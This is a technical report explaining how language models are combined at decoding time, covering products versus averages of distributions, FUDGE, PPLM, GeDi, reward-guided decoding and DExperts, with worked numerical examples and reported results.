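# Combining language models at decoding time: speculative decoding, FUDGE, DExperts, contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning

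## Next-token distributions and two ways to combine them

Decoding-time combination of language models means running several models, or a language model and a classifier, and combining their predictions to choose each next token. Engineers do this to generate text faster, steer its content, keep it coherent, or give a large model the effect of extra training without training it. The models' parameters stay unchanged, whereas model merging averages the parameters of several models into one. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!*, point out that merging works only for models with the same architecture and compatible parameters, which in most cases means models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Other systems send each question to the model that suits it best or pick among finished answers, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language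 Models*, class as ensembling before and after inference, respectively.

The five methods in this report all operate on the next-token distribution. Speculative decoding uses an accept-or-reject procedure, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The other four methods are variations on multiplying distributions together. FUDGE multiplies a model's predictions by those of a classifier that estimates whether the finished text will have a desired attribute. DExperts adds the logits of one small model to those of a base model and subtracts those of another. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's. Proxy-tuning applies to a large model's predictions the change that training made in a small model's.

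### How a language model generates text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It takes a prefix, made up of the prompt and all tokens generated so far, and outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the program picks "all", it appends the token to the prefix and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

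Inside the model, the last step before the probabilities is a list of raw scores, one per token, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If s(v) is the logit of token v after prefix x, then

p(v | x) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. A logit is therefore the token's log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability.

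The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of each token given everything before it.

p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probability of the sentence "I want English food" with a model that predicts each word from only the one before it. They built the model from questions put to a restaurant guide. The factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68 (the last is the probability that the sentence ends after "food"), and their product is about 0.00003. Products of many probabilities soon become too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms instead.

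Given a distribution, the program still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, but this can miss the most probable text. For example, suppose token A has probability 0.6 but each of its continuations has at most 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and one continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and gets a text with probability 0.18 at best, although the text through B has 0.36. The most probable text is also not always a good one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recall in their survey of generation algorithms, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty sentence. They borrow a comparison with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence is not typical.

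Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities. By the chain rule, each text then appears with the probability the model assigns to it. The tail of each next-token distribution contains many unsuitable tokens, and if the model gives each of them slightly too much probability, sampling will eventually pick one in a long text.

Most systems therefore adjust the distribution before they sample. Temperature divides all logits by a number τ. In the example above, τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities before renormalising, which raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Truncation removes the tail outright:

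- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them to sum to one. With k = 2, "all" and "the" remain, at 0.57 and 0.43.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a given total. With a total of 0.9, three tokens survive here, because the first two reach only 0.77. After a prefix with one obvious continuation, a single token may be enough.

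Truncation is one source of exact zeros, so it matters whether a system truncates before or after it combines two models.

### The average

The older of the two classical rules began as a cure for zeros. Before neural networks, the standard language model was the n-gram model, which estimates the next word's probability by counting how often it followed the last few words in a training corpus. A corpus may contain "ruby" and "slippers", to take Jurafsky and Martin's example, and just happen not to contain "ruby slippers". The count is zero, the estimate is zero, and by the chain rule any sentence with the phrase has probability zero as well. The remedy is to mix in estimates from shorter contexts, for which the corpus has more data:

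p(word | last two words) = w₃ p₃(word | last two words) + w₂ p₂(word | last word) + w₁ p₁(word)

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and practitioners choose them to fit text held out from training. The formula works for any component models, including ones built from different corpora. In *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, Heafield, Geigle and colleagues trace this linear interpolation to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980.

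In machine learning, the same rule is called a mixture. In a mixture of experts, which *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits to Jordan and Jacobs (1994), the weights can depend on the input, so that each component gets the most weight where it is strongest. (The name now also refers to a different technique, a way of building the layers inside one large network.) One can sample from a mixture by picking one of the models at random, according to the weights, and drawing the token from that model alone.

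### The product

The alternative is to multiply the probabilities and divide by their sum, so that the result is again a distribution:

p(v | x) = p₁(v | x)^w₁ × p₂(v | x)^w₂ / Z, where Z is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary.

Language modellers call this log-linear interpolation, which Heafield and colleagues attribute to Klakow (1998). The weights are now exponents and can be any real numbers. A weight above one sharpens a model's distribution, and a weight between zero and one flattens it. A negative weight divides by the model, and Heafield and colleagues already mention using one to divide a model of mixed text by a model of the unwanted kind. DExperts, contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning all depend on negative weights.

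Hinton set out the general theory in *Products of Experts* (1999) and the longer *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). (Contrastive divergence is a training method unrelated to contrastive decoding.) Hinton objected that a mixture of vague models stays vague, because an average never gives an outcome more probability than the most favourable component does. A product can be much sharper than its factors. If two models both give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to three tokens, their average is the same distribution, but their normalised product is about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Each factor can therefore specialise. In Hinton's illustration for sentences, one expert checks that the tenses agree, another checks that subject and verb agree in number, and a sentence needs a good score from both.

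That sharpening helps only if the two models are based on separate evidence. If they learned the same thing from the same data, the plain product counts it twice. Weights that sum to one prevent this double counting, since combining two identical models then yields the distribution they share. This version is a weighted geometric mean, which statisticians had studied as the "logarithmic opinion pool" well before Hinton.

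The 2002 paper notes in a footnote that the factors need not be probability distributions, as long as they are positive, because dividing their product by Z makes the total 1. This later mattered for steering: a language model's probabilities can also be multiplied by a classifier's scores, even though the classifier can't generate text.

Translation and speech recognition put the product to work early. A translation model needs pairs of sentences in two languages, and these are scarce, whereas a language model can train on any text in the target language. The combined system ranks each candidate token by

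log p(v | source sentence, x) from the translation model + w × log p(v | x) from the language model.

In speech recognition, a recording replaces the source sentence. Neural-network researchers call this shallow fusion because the two networks are combined only at their outputs. The formula omits Z, and Heafield and colleagues note that ignoring normalisation is common in both fields. This is harmless when ranking candidates that follow the same prefix, since they all share the same Z. It does affect beam search, which compares several partial texts as it extends them, because each prefix has its own Z. Random sampling always requires Z.

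### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and two models assign them probabilities p₁ = (0.9, 0.1, 0) and p₂ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The average gives each model a weight of one half, and the product uses exponents of one.

| Token | p₁ | p₂ | Average | p₁ × p₂ | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
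| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |

Token C has the highest probability under the second model and zero probability under the first. Averaging the two distributions gives it a probability of 0.25, but multiplying them gives it zero, however probable it is under the second model. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* describes the most probable outcome under a product as the one "least objectionable to all experts", and *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) compares the mixture to a logical "or" and the product to a logical "and".

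With neural models the veto is usually only partial, because a softmax yields no exact zeros. If C has a probability of 0.001 under the first model, taken from B's share, it gets about 0.4% of the product. That is small, but sampling could still pick such a token somewhere in a text of a thousand tokens.

The two methods also differ when the second model gives every token the same probability, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The plain product is still p₁, because every token is multiplied by the same factor. The average is about (0.62, 0.22, 0.17), which is closer to uniform than p₁. This is a strong argument for using the product for steering. At most positions in a text, a classifier for politeness, for example, would score the possible next tokens about equally, and it should leave the language model's distribution unchanged there.

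Hinton also described the product as a sampling procedure in which each expert draws an outcome independently and all of them redraw until they agree. In the example, the two models agree on A with probability 0.09 and on B with probability 0.04, so a round succeeds with probability 0.13, which is Z, and getting a token takes nearly eight rounds on average. Generating tokens this way is unnecessary, since a computer can do the multiplication over a single vocabulary. The multiplication is infeasible over whole texts, so the wasted draws become a real problem there.

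In practice programs carry out the product by adding logits. Let s₁ and s₂ be the logits of the two models. The softmax of their sum is proportional to

exp(s₁(v) + s₂(v)) = exp(s₁(v)) × exp(s₂(v)),

and each factor on the right is the model's probability for v times a constant that does not depend on v. The constants cancel when the softmax normalises, which leaves p₁(v) × p₂(v) / Z. For A, the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to −2.41; for B, those of 0.1 and 0.4 add up to −3.22. The difference is 0.81, and exp(0.81) is 2.25, the ratio of 0.09 to 0.04 in the table. Subtracting logits is division by the same reasoning. When a paper writes its method as arithmetic on logits, it is describing a product of distributions, whether or not it uses the term.

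### What each rule is best at

Two measures of how far a combined distribution lies from its components recur throughout this literature. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the log ratio of a token's probability under p to its probability under q. The total variation distance is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)| over all tokens, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of tokens.

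Total variation is symmetric, and for the two models in the example it is 0.8. The KL divergence is not symmetric: D(p₁‖p₂) is 1.84, but D(p₂‖p₁) is infinite, because p₂ gives half its probability to a token that p₁ excludes. This asymmetry accounts for the behaviour of the two rules. As Chan and colleagues set out, the average is the distribution q that minimises the weighted sum of the divergences D(pₖ‖q) from the models to q, and to keep that sum finite q must cover everything that any model considers possible. The product with weights summing to one minimises the sum in the other direction, D(q‖pₖ), where any probability placed on an excluded token costs infinitely much. (Both rules belong to one family of generalised means.)

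Hinton offered a further argument for the product. Let P be the true distribution and G the weighted geometric mean of the models. Writing out the logarithms gives

D(P‖G) = Σ wₖ D(P‖pₖ) + log Z,

and Z is at most one, so G is never further from the truth than the models are on average. Suppose the truth in the example were (0.5, 0.5, 0). The two models then have divergences of 0.51 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.71. Their geometric mean with equal weights is (0.6, 0.4, 0), at a divergence of only 0.02. The gain comes from C: the models disagree about a token that never occurs, and the disagreement makes Z small.

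This theorem does not settle the choice, because the average satisfies the same kind of bound. Its divergence from that truth is 0.35, also below the mean of 0.71. If the truth were (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the average would have zero divergence and the product would have infinite divergence. The product is better when each model is right about the tokens it rules out. Averaging is safer when a model assigns zero probability only because of gaps in its training data, as with "ruby slippers".

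Products have tended to do better than averages in experiments. Heafield and colleagues combined n-gram models from 21 corpora, none of them made of TED talks, to predict the text of TED talks. The log-linear combination (a product) reached a perplexity of 72.58, a bit over 4% lower than the 75.91 of the linear one (an average). Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a test text, normalised for length, so lower is better. Chan and colleagues also found that products beat averages on several generation tasks with modern models, though they combined the probabilities of whole texts. Still, most of the token-level ensembles that Chen and colleagues survey use averages. These ensembles mostly combine general-purpose models to get better answers.

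### Five questions for any combination rule

Neither rule is right or wrong until someone says what the combination is for. Five questions bring the purpose out.

1. Which distribution should the result follow? Someone who only wants speed wants the large model's own distribution, unchanged. Someone who steers a model wants a different one, and has to say which.
2. What must the models share? Both rules work token by token, so an entry in one model's list has to stand for the same piece of text in the other's. Models with different vocabularies need some translation first.
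3. What access does the method need? Averages and products both take full next-token distributions as input. Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold these, partly for security, and offer settings such as temperature instead.
4. What does it cost? For n-gram models the expensive part was Z, a sum over a vocabulary that could run to millions of words at every query. A neural model computes all its logits anyway, so Z is cheap, and the expense lies in running a second or third model for every token.
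5. What does it guarantee? An average with weight w on a model gives every token at least w times that model's probability. A product excludes whatever one of its factors excludes, provided the zero is exact. Both promises concern a single token. Multiplying and renormalising at every step does not, in general, give the same distribution over texts as multiplying the probabilities of the finished texts.

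## FUDGE: steering with a classifier that predicts the finished text

Getting a language model to write formally, or about science, can be defined as sampling from p(text | a), the model's own distribution restricted to texts with the attribute a. In principle, a program could do this by generating complete texts and discarding those without the attribute. But if one text in ten thousand qualifies, each usable text takes ten thousand attempts on average, so researchers looked for ways to steer the model while it writes.

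### Steering before FUDGE

The direct way to generate text with a given attribute is to train a class-conditional model, which takes the attribute as an extra input or learns only from texts that have it. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from 2019, was trained from scratch with 55 attribute codes. Fine-tuning an existing model takes less computation, but *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) points out that it is hard to separate the attribute from the other differences between the new training texts and the model's original output. For example, a model fine-tuned on business letters to make its writing formal will probably also write about business.

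*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers a language model by altering its stored vectors and leaves its parameters unchanged. A transformer, the standard network for language models, stores vectors for every past token and uses them to compute the next one. At each step, PPLM runs the language model once and scores the text with a small attribute model, which can be a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier. It then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the stored vectors and shifts them in three to ten small steps that raise the score. It runs the language model again on the altered vectors and samples a token. Without further constraints, this produces unnatural text that scores well without having the desired attribute. PPLM therefore also penalises the KL divergence from the unaltered distribution, and samples from a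 weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one.

"Plug and Play Language Models" tested its method, PPLM, on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Human judges found 11.1% of the unsteered passages on topic and 46.9% of the steered ones. Generating several unsteered passages and keeping the one with the best score reached only 15.8%, while combining this selection with steering reached 51.7%. For sentiment, the combination raised the share of passages with the right tone from 19.3% to 73.7%. PPLM needs several forward and backward passes per token and access to the model's internals.

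*GeDi* (2020), by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, uses small class-conditional models as classifiers for a larger model's text. One distribution is conditioned on the desired attribute and the other on its opposite. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | x, v) = p(x, v | a) / [p(x, v | a) + p(x, v | not a)],

where x is the prefix and v a candidate for the next token. If the text with "terrible" added is three times as probable under the negative model as under the positive one, its probability of being positive is 0.25. A language model outputs probabilities for all candidates at once, so two passes are enough to classify the whole vocabulary.

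GeDi is a form of weighted decoding, an approach that changes only the next-token distribution and had a poor reputation. In one of PPLM's comparisons, 35.7% of passages from a weighted-decoding baseline were on topic, compared with 47.8% of PPLM's, and the baseline did no better on sentiment than the unsteered model. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the model's internal vectors works better than reweighting its output.

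Yang and Klein had a different explanation. Earlier versions of weighted decoding, they argued, scored whether the text so far had the attribute. With a list of topic words, this means adding a constant to the logit of every listed word. When they tried it on a fantasy topic, a constant of 2 had almost no effect and a constant of 4 worked. At 8 the text became very repetitive, with the number of distinct word pairs per word of text falling from 0.74 to 0.09. A bonus for listed words also doesn't help with words that lead up to them. For example, a story about space might well begin with "a mysterious ship", though "ship" is not on the list.

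### The rule

FUDGE stands for "Future Discriminators for Generation". Its rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

p(v | x, a) = p(v | x) × p(a | x, v) / p(a | x).

The first factor on the right is the base model's next-token probability. The second is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute if v comes next. The denominator is the same for every v, so a program can ignore it and renormalise:

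p(v | x, a) ∝ p(v | x) × p(a | x, v).

By the chain rule, sampling every token this way produces each text with the target probability, p(text | a). The sampling rule is a product of two probabilities, each with an exponent of one.

Suppose the desired attribute is formality and the base model gives "want" a probability of 0.5, "prefer" 0.2 and "like" 0.3. The classifier estimates that the finished text will be formal with probability 0.3 after "want", 0.9 after "prefer" and 0.2 after "like".

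| Token | Base model | Classifier | Product | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| prefer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| like | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

"Prefer" goes from least probable to most probable, while "want" remains a serious candidate because the base model favours it so strongly.

Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of texts labelled as having or lacking the attribute, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens yields 20 examples, all labelled formal, even though its first few words could also have opened an informal sentence. Because many texts share such openings, a classifier that fits the data well outputs, for each prefix, the share of its continuations that have the attribute.

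Running the classifier on every possible next token would be slow, so FUDGE scores only the base model's 200 most probable tokens and drops the rest. In the topic experiment below, the score was 0.54 with 100 tokens, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

FUDGE can steer toward several attributes at once. If the attributes are independent given the prefix, the probability of having all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, so the program adds each classifier's log-probability to the base model's logits. If the attributes overlap, this counts the shared evidence twice, as plain products do. For example, two classifiers that both detect formality would turn factors of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.81 and 0.09, and steer much harder than Bayes' rule warrants. The classifier's log-probability can also be multiplied by a steering strength λ. Yang and Klein mention this option for couplets and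 translation but don't use it, because the result is no longer p(text | a).

FUDGE needs only the base model's output logits. PPLM also needs gradients, which the GPT-3 API did not provide when Yang and Klein wrote their paper, so it could not be used with GPT-3. FUDGE's classifier must use the same tokens as the base model, but it can work with any base model that uses those tokens.

### When the rule is exact

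The derivation assumes a perfect classifier. Write c(x) for the classifier's value at prefix x. The true probability that a text will turn out formal is an average over the tokens that might come next, so a perfect classifier satisfies

c(x) = Σ p(v | x) × c(x, v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

In the example the right-hand side is 0.39, the sum of the product column, so the classifier should have output 0.39 before any of the three words appeared. If this consistency condition holds at every prefix and the classifier is right about finished texts, then working backwards from the last token shows that it is right at every prefix too. Each token's probability is then multiplied by exactly c(x, v) / c(x), with no need to renormalise. When the adjusted probabilities are multiplied along a text, the ratios cancel except for the last numerator and the first denominator, and the product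 is p(text | a).

Suppose instead that the classifier gives "prefer" 0.9, but its values one token later average only 0.45, and the later values are correct. "Prefer" should then have had a probability of 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, but FUDGE gave it 0.46. Renormalising at the next step makes the probabilities there sum to one, but doesn't correct the excess of texts that have already used "prefer".

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (NADO; Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) bounds the effect of such errors. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true probability, the KL divergence between the exact steered distribution and the actual one is below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the estimates also satisfy the consistency condition, the bound is 2 ln δ at any length. For 100 tokens and errors of up to 10%, the two bounds are 19.3 and 0.19. NADO therefore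 trains its classifier on texts sampled from the base model, with an added penalty for violating the condition. *DiNADO* (2023) later fixed flaws in the design of that classifier.

The average in the condition is taken over the base model's own next tokens, and Meng and colleagues criticise FUDGE for training classifiers on data that model did not generate. This criticism applies mainly to translation, since Yang and Klein trained their couplet and topic classifiers on ten million texts generated by GPT-2. It applies more strongly to GeDi, because plain Bayes' rule automatically satisfies the condition for a mixture of GeDi's two class-conditional distributions, not for the model that generates the text.

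### Couplets, topics and formal translations

In Yang and Klein's first task, the model received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A rule-based program checked the results. FUDGE used one small classifier each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and added their log-probabilities. The classifiers learned from text generated by GPT-2, which contained almost no correct couplets.

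The second task covered seven topics, each given as a list of words. For each topic, every method wrote three 80-token passages from each of 20 neutral openings, 420 passages in all. FUDGE's classifier estimated whether a given word would appear later in the text. Adding the log-probabilities for all N listed words would have required all of them to appear, so Yang and Klein scaled the sum by 4/N, as if requiring four words picked at random. They measured success by counting distinct words from a second, hidden list of related words, so that repeating words from the given list did not raise the score.

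| Method | Correct couplets | Hidden topic words per passage | Distinct word triples (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Weighted decoding | not run | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

FUDGE completed twice as many couplets correctly as the fine-tuned model. PPLM completed none. Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor, perhaps because they used the language model's last hidden layer, where that information may be hard to extract. Shakespeare's own lines scored 0.45, mostly because the checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. One of FUDGE's successes, written to rhyme with "fear", was "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." "Clear" would have rhymed directly after "That's", but the line needed ten syllables, and "pretty"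 supplied the missing two. The constraint reduced quality somewhat. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9, and the average score from an automatic grammar checker fell from 0.52 to 0.44, the same as for the fine-tuned model.

On topics, FUDGE's lead over PPLM was smaller by the automatic measure (p = 0.04), but human judges marked 74% of FUDGE's passages as on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and rated the two about equally fluent. PPLM ran without its extra step of picking the best of several passages. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the 420 passages, and PPLM took a few hours. Weighted decoding used fewer hidden words than the unsteered model. FUDGE only reweights the model's output, so these results are evidence against the earlier conclusion that reweighting is inherently weak.

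The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The classifier learned only from English sentences about entertainment and music, labelled for formality. Yang and Klein assumed that formality is independent of what the Spanish sentence means. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts overlaps with reference translations, and formality with a second classifier trained on a different subject. With an off-the-shelf translation model, FUDGE raised BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96 and average formality from 0.45 to 0.51. With a model fine-tuned on such conversations, BLEU barely changed (22.03 to 22.18) and formality rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to at least 0.96, but BLEU fell by more than half because the meaning was lost. FUDGE's gains are modest, and many of its changes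 only corrected punctuation or capital letters. NADO later beat it by 3 BLEU points on formal translation and also produced more formal text, which fits the criticism about mismatched training data.

### From attributes to rewards

An attribute is either present or absent, while many goals come in degrees. Developers often express them through a reward model, a network that scores a whole response and usually learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. With r(text) for the reward and λ for the steering strength, the usual target is

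q(text) ∝ p(text) × exp(λ r(text)),

which is also the optimum of tuning that raises the reward while penalising the KL divergence from the base model. The FUDGE derivation carries over. Summing over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text gives

q(v | x) = p(v | x) × E[exp(λ r) | x, v] / E[exp(λ r) | x].

Here, the expected value of exp(λ r) given the prefix, where r is the reward, takes the place of the classifier's probability. FUDGE is the special case that replaces exp(λ r) with 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for all others.

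Most methods use a simpler factor, exp(λ E[r | x, v]), which averages the reward before exponentiating. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.5, token B leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and λ is 4. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so the simpler rule gives each a factor of 7.4. The exact factors are 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B. B's is higher because steering continues after this token and will lead to the reward of 1 about 98% of the time. The expected reward is instead the average if the base model finishes the text unsteered.

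*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) reduced the computation needed for the simpler rule. Its reward model is a small GPT-2 that predicts the final score from any prefix, trained with more weight on later prefixes. The model processes text in one direction only, so it can reuse its results for earlier tokens when a new one is added. With k candidates per step and m steps, it processes on the order of k × m tokens, compared with k × m² for a model that had to reprocess the text at each step. RAD adds λ times the predicted reward to the logits of the top k candidates and discards all others.

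Deng and Raffel tested it on prompts that can lead GPT-2 Large to produce toxic text. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores. The compute figures below are estimates of arithmetic operations relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Cost, GPT-2 Large | Cost, LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
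| Unsteered | 0.384 | 11.3 | 1× | 1× |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 32.6 | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 60.0 | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| RAD (k = 20, λ = 50) | 0.183 | 13.1 | 3.4× | 1.03× |
| Quark (tuned model) | 0.196 | 12.5 | 1× | 1× |

RAD matches Quark, a model tuned for the purpose, though Quark's figures come from an earlier paper that used an older version of the toxicity scorer. Part of RAD's advantage in perplexity comes from choosing among few candidates. With k = 50 and the same λ, toxicity stays at 0.183 but perplexity is 17.6. The steering is also very strong, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at λ = 50 a difference of 0.1 between two candidates changes their odds by a factor of about 150.

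The overhead columns show that this family suits large models. The reward model stays small while the base model grows, so the overhead shrinks from 240% to 3%, whereas PPLM runs the large model several times. These figures count only operations, so they leave out the memory and time taken by copying stored vectors for k candidates. Steering was also weaker on the larger model. At λ = 100, toxicity fell to 0.148 with GPT-2 Large but only to 0.232 with LLaMA 65B. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from the GPT-2 reward model, which distorts the scores.

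### Learning the value of a prefix

In reinforcement learning, the expected reward from a given point onward is called a value function. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, showed that the simpler rule is the exact optimum of a different objective, which at every token maximizes λ times the gain in expected reward minus the KL divergence from the base model at that token. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the one over whole texts.

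Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways to learn the value function. The first, FUDGE's method, trains the scorer on texts written by the base model to predict the final reward from each prefix. They proved that under regularity assumptions this training converges to a stationary point of the ideal objective, which uses the true values. The second, CD-Q, uses the consistency condition, called a Bellman equation in reinforcement learning. It trains the value at each prefix towards the average of the scorer's own values one token later, and needs the actual reward only at the end of the text. CD-Q can learn from texts that other models wrote, and its predictions of response length were much less noisy than those of FUDGE's method.

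With length as the reward and a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, both scorers achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than models tuned with DPO or IPO, two methods that train directly on preferences. But steering token by token brought little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness. On test data, the scorers correctly identified which response people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

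Choosing among longer pieces of text helped more. Mudgal and colleagues sampled K continuations of M tokens each, kept the one with the highest value and repeated. When the goal was length, six candidates per block did as well as picking the best of 50 complete responses. When the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing blocks worked clearly better than token-by-token steering, but picking among complete responses was still better. This method replaces the product rule with a search over partial texts, which particle methods develop further. The scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, where it did about as well as picking the best of several complete responses.

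Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed the separate score for each candidate. Reward models trained on complete responses misjudge partial ones, and finishing the text for every candidate is expensive. GenARM's reward model is itself a language model, π, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities, Σ log π(v | x). Training raises this sum for the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The next token then follows

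q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) × π(v | x)^λ,

an ordinary product of two language models, at the cost of one pass through each. According to Xu and colleagues, it beat earlier decoding-time methods and matched DPO, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters could guide a base model with 70 billion.

They also proved that any reward function equals such a sum up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. But the proof concerns distributions over whole texts, while GenARM renormalises at every token. Training π to rank finished responses does not force the normalising sums to cancel along the text, as they do for a consistent classifier. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that GenARM samples from the target it describes.

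To balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM multiplies in one reward model per goal, each with its own exponent. Users can change the balance by adjusting the exponents, without retraining, but every goal adds another model to run. *PARM* (2025) replaces these reward models with a single one that takes the desired balance into account, and *UniARM* (2026) also works towards a single reward model.

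### Work in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to learn the values. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to training every prefix on the reward of the one text that followed it, since a prefix's value should be an average over many continuations. Its method requires only that the predicted values along a text agree in aggregate with the reward, and the paper reports better value estimates and steering. The objection is weaker than it seems, because training on single outcomes does converge towards the average with enough samples from the base model, as Mudgal and colleagues showed. The difficulty is noise when there are few samples, which fits their own comparison of the two scorers.

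Setting λ by hand is another weakness, particularly when one score measures quality and another measures harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) automatically calibrates the trade-off between reward and safety cost, then passes the combined score to whichever decoding method the user prefers. *SyRuP* (2026) uses token rewards to make models follow the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It also uses the change in the base model's logits when the actual system prompt replaces a neutral one, and it reranks only tokens that were already plausible. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) extends the approach beyond text by attaching a small scoring head to a model that generates the codes of recommended items.

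Reweighting can only promote candidates that the base model already produces. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) therefore uses the reward model's gradients to insert "nudging" tokens at a few positions, whereas PPLM computed gradients at every token.

Computing the guidance is again a bottleneck in diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. *FastGuide* (2026) finds that it takes up most of their generation time. The method therefore computes the guidance once for a group of tokens and reruns only the language model after filling in each one.

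## DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) dropped the classification step of FUDGE and GeDi and combined the predictions of three language models directly. The three were the base model, a small expert model fine-tuned on text with the desired attribute, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the undesired one.

### The rule

All three models process the same prefix and output logits: z from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The program samples the next token from

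q = softmax(z + λ(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where λ is the steering strength. Written with probabilities, the same rule is

q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) × [p⁺(v | x) / p⁻(v | x)]^λ.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Continuing with "her" suggests violence, while "his" might lead to "his coat". Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would not catch the problem, but a model trained on toxic text gives "her" the higher probability. The numbers below are invented.

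| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert / anti-expert | Result, λ = 1 | Result, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| his | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

At λ = 1, the scores before renormalising are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12. Each further increase of 1 in λ multiplies the odds of "his" by seven.

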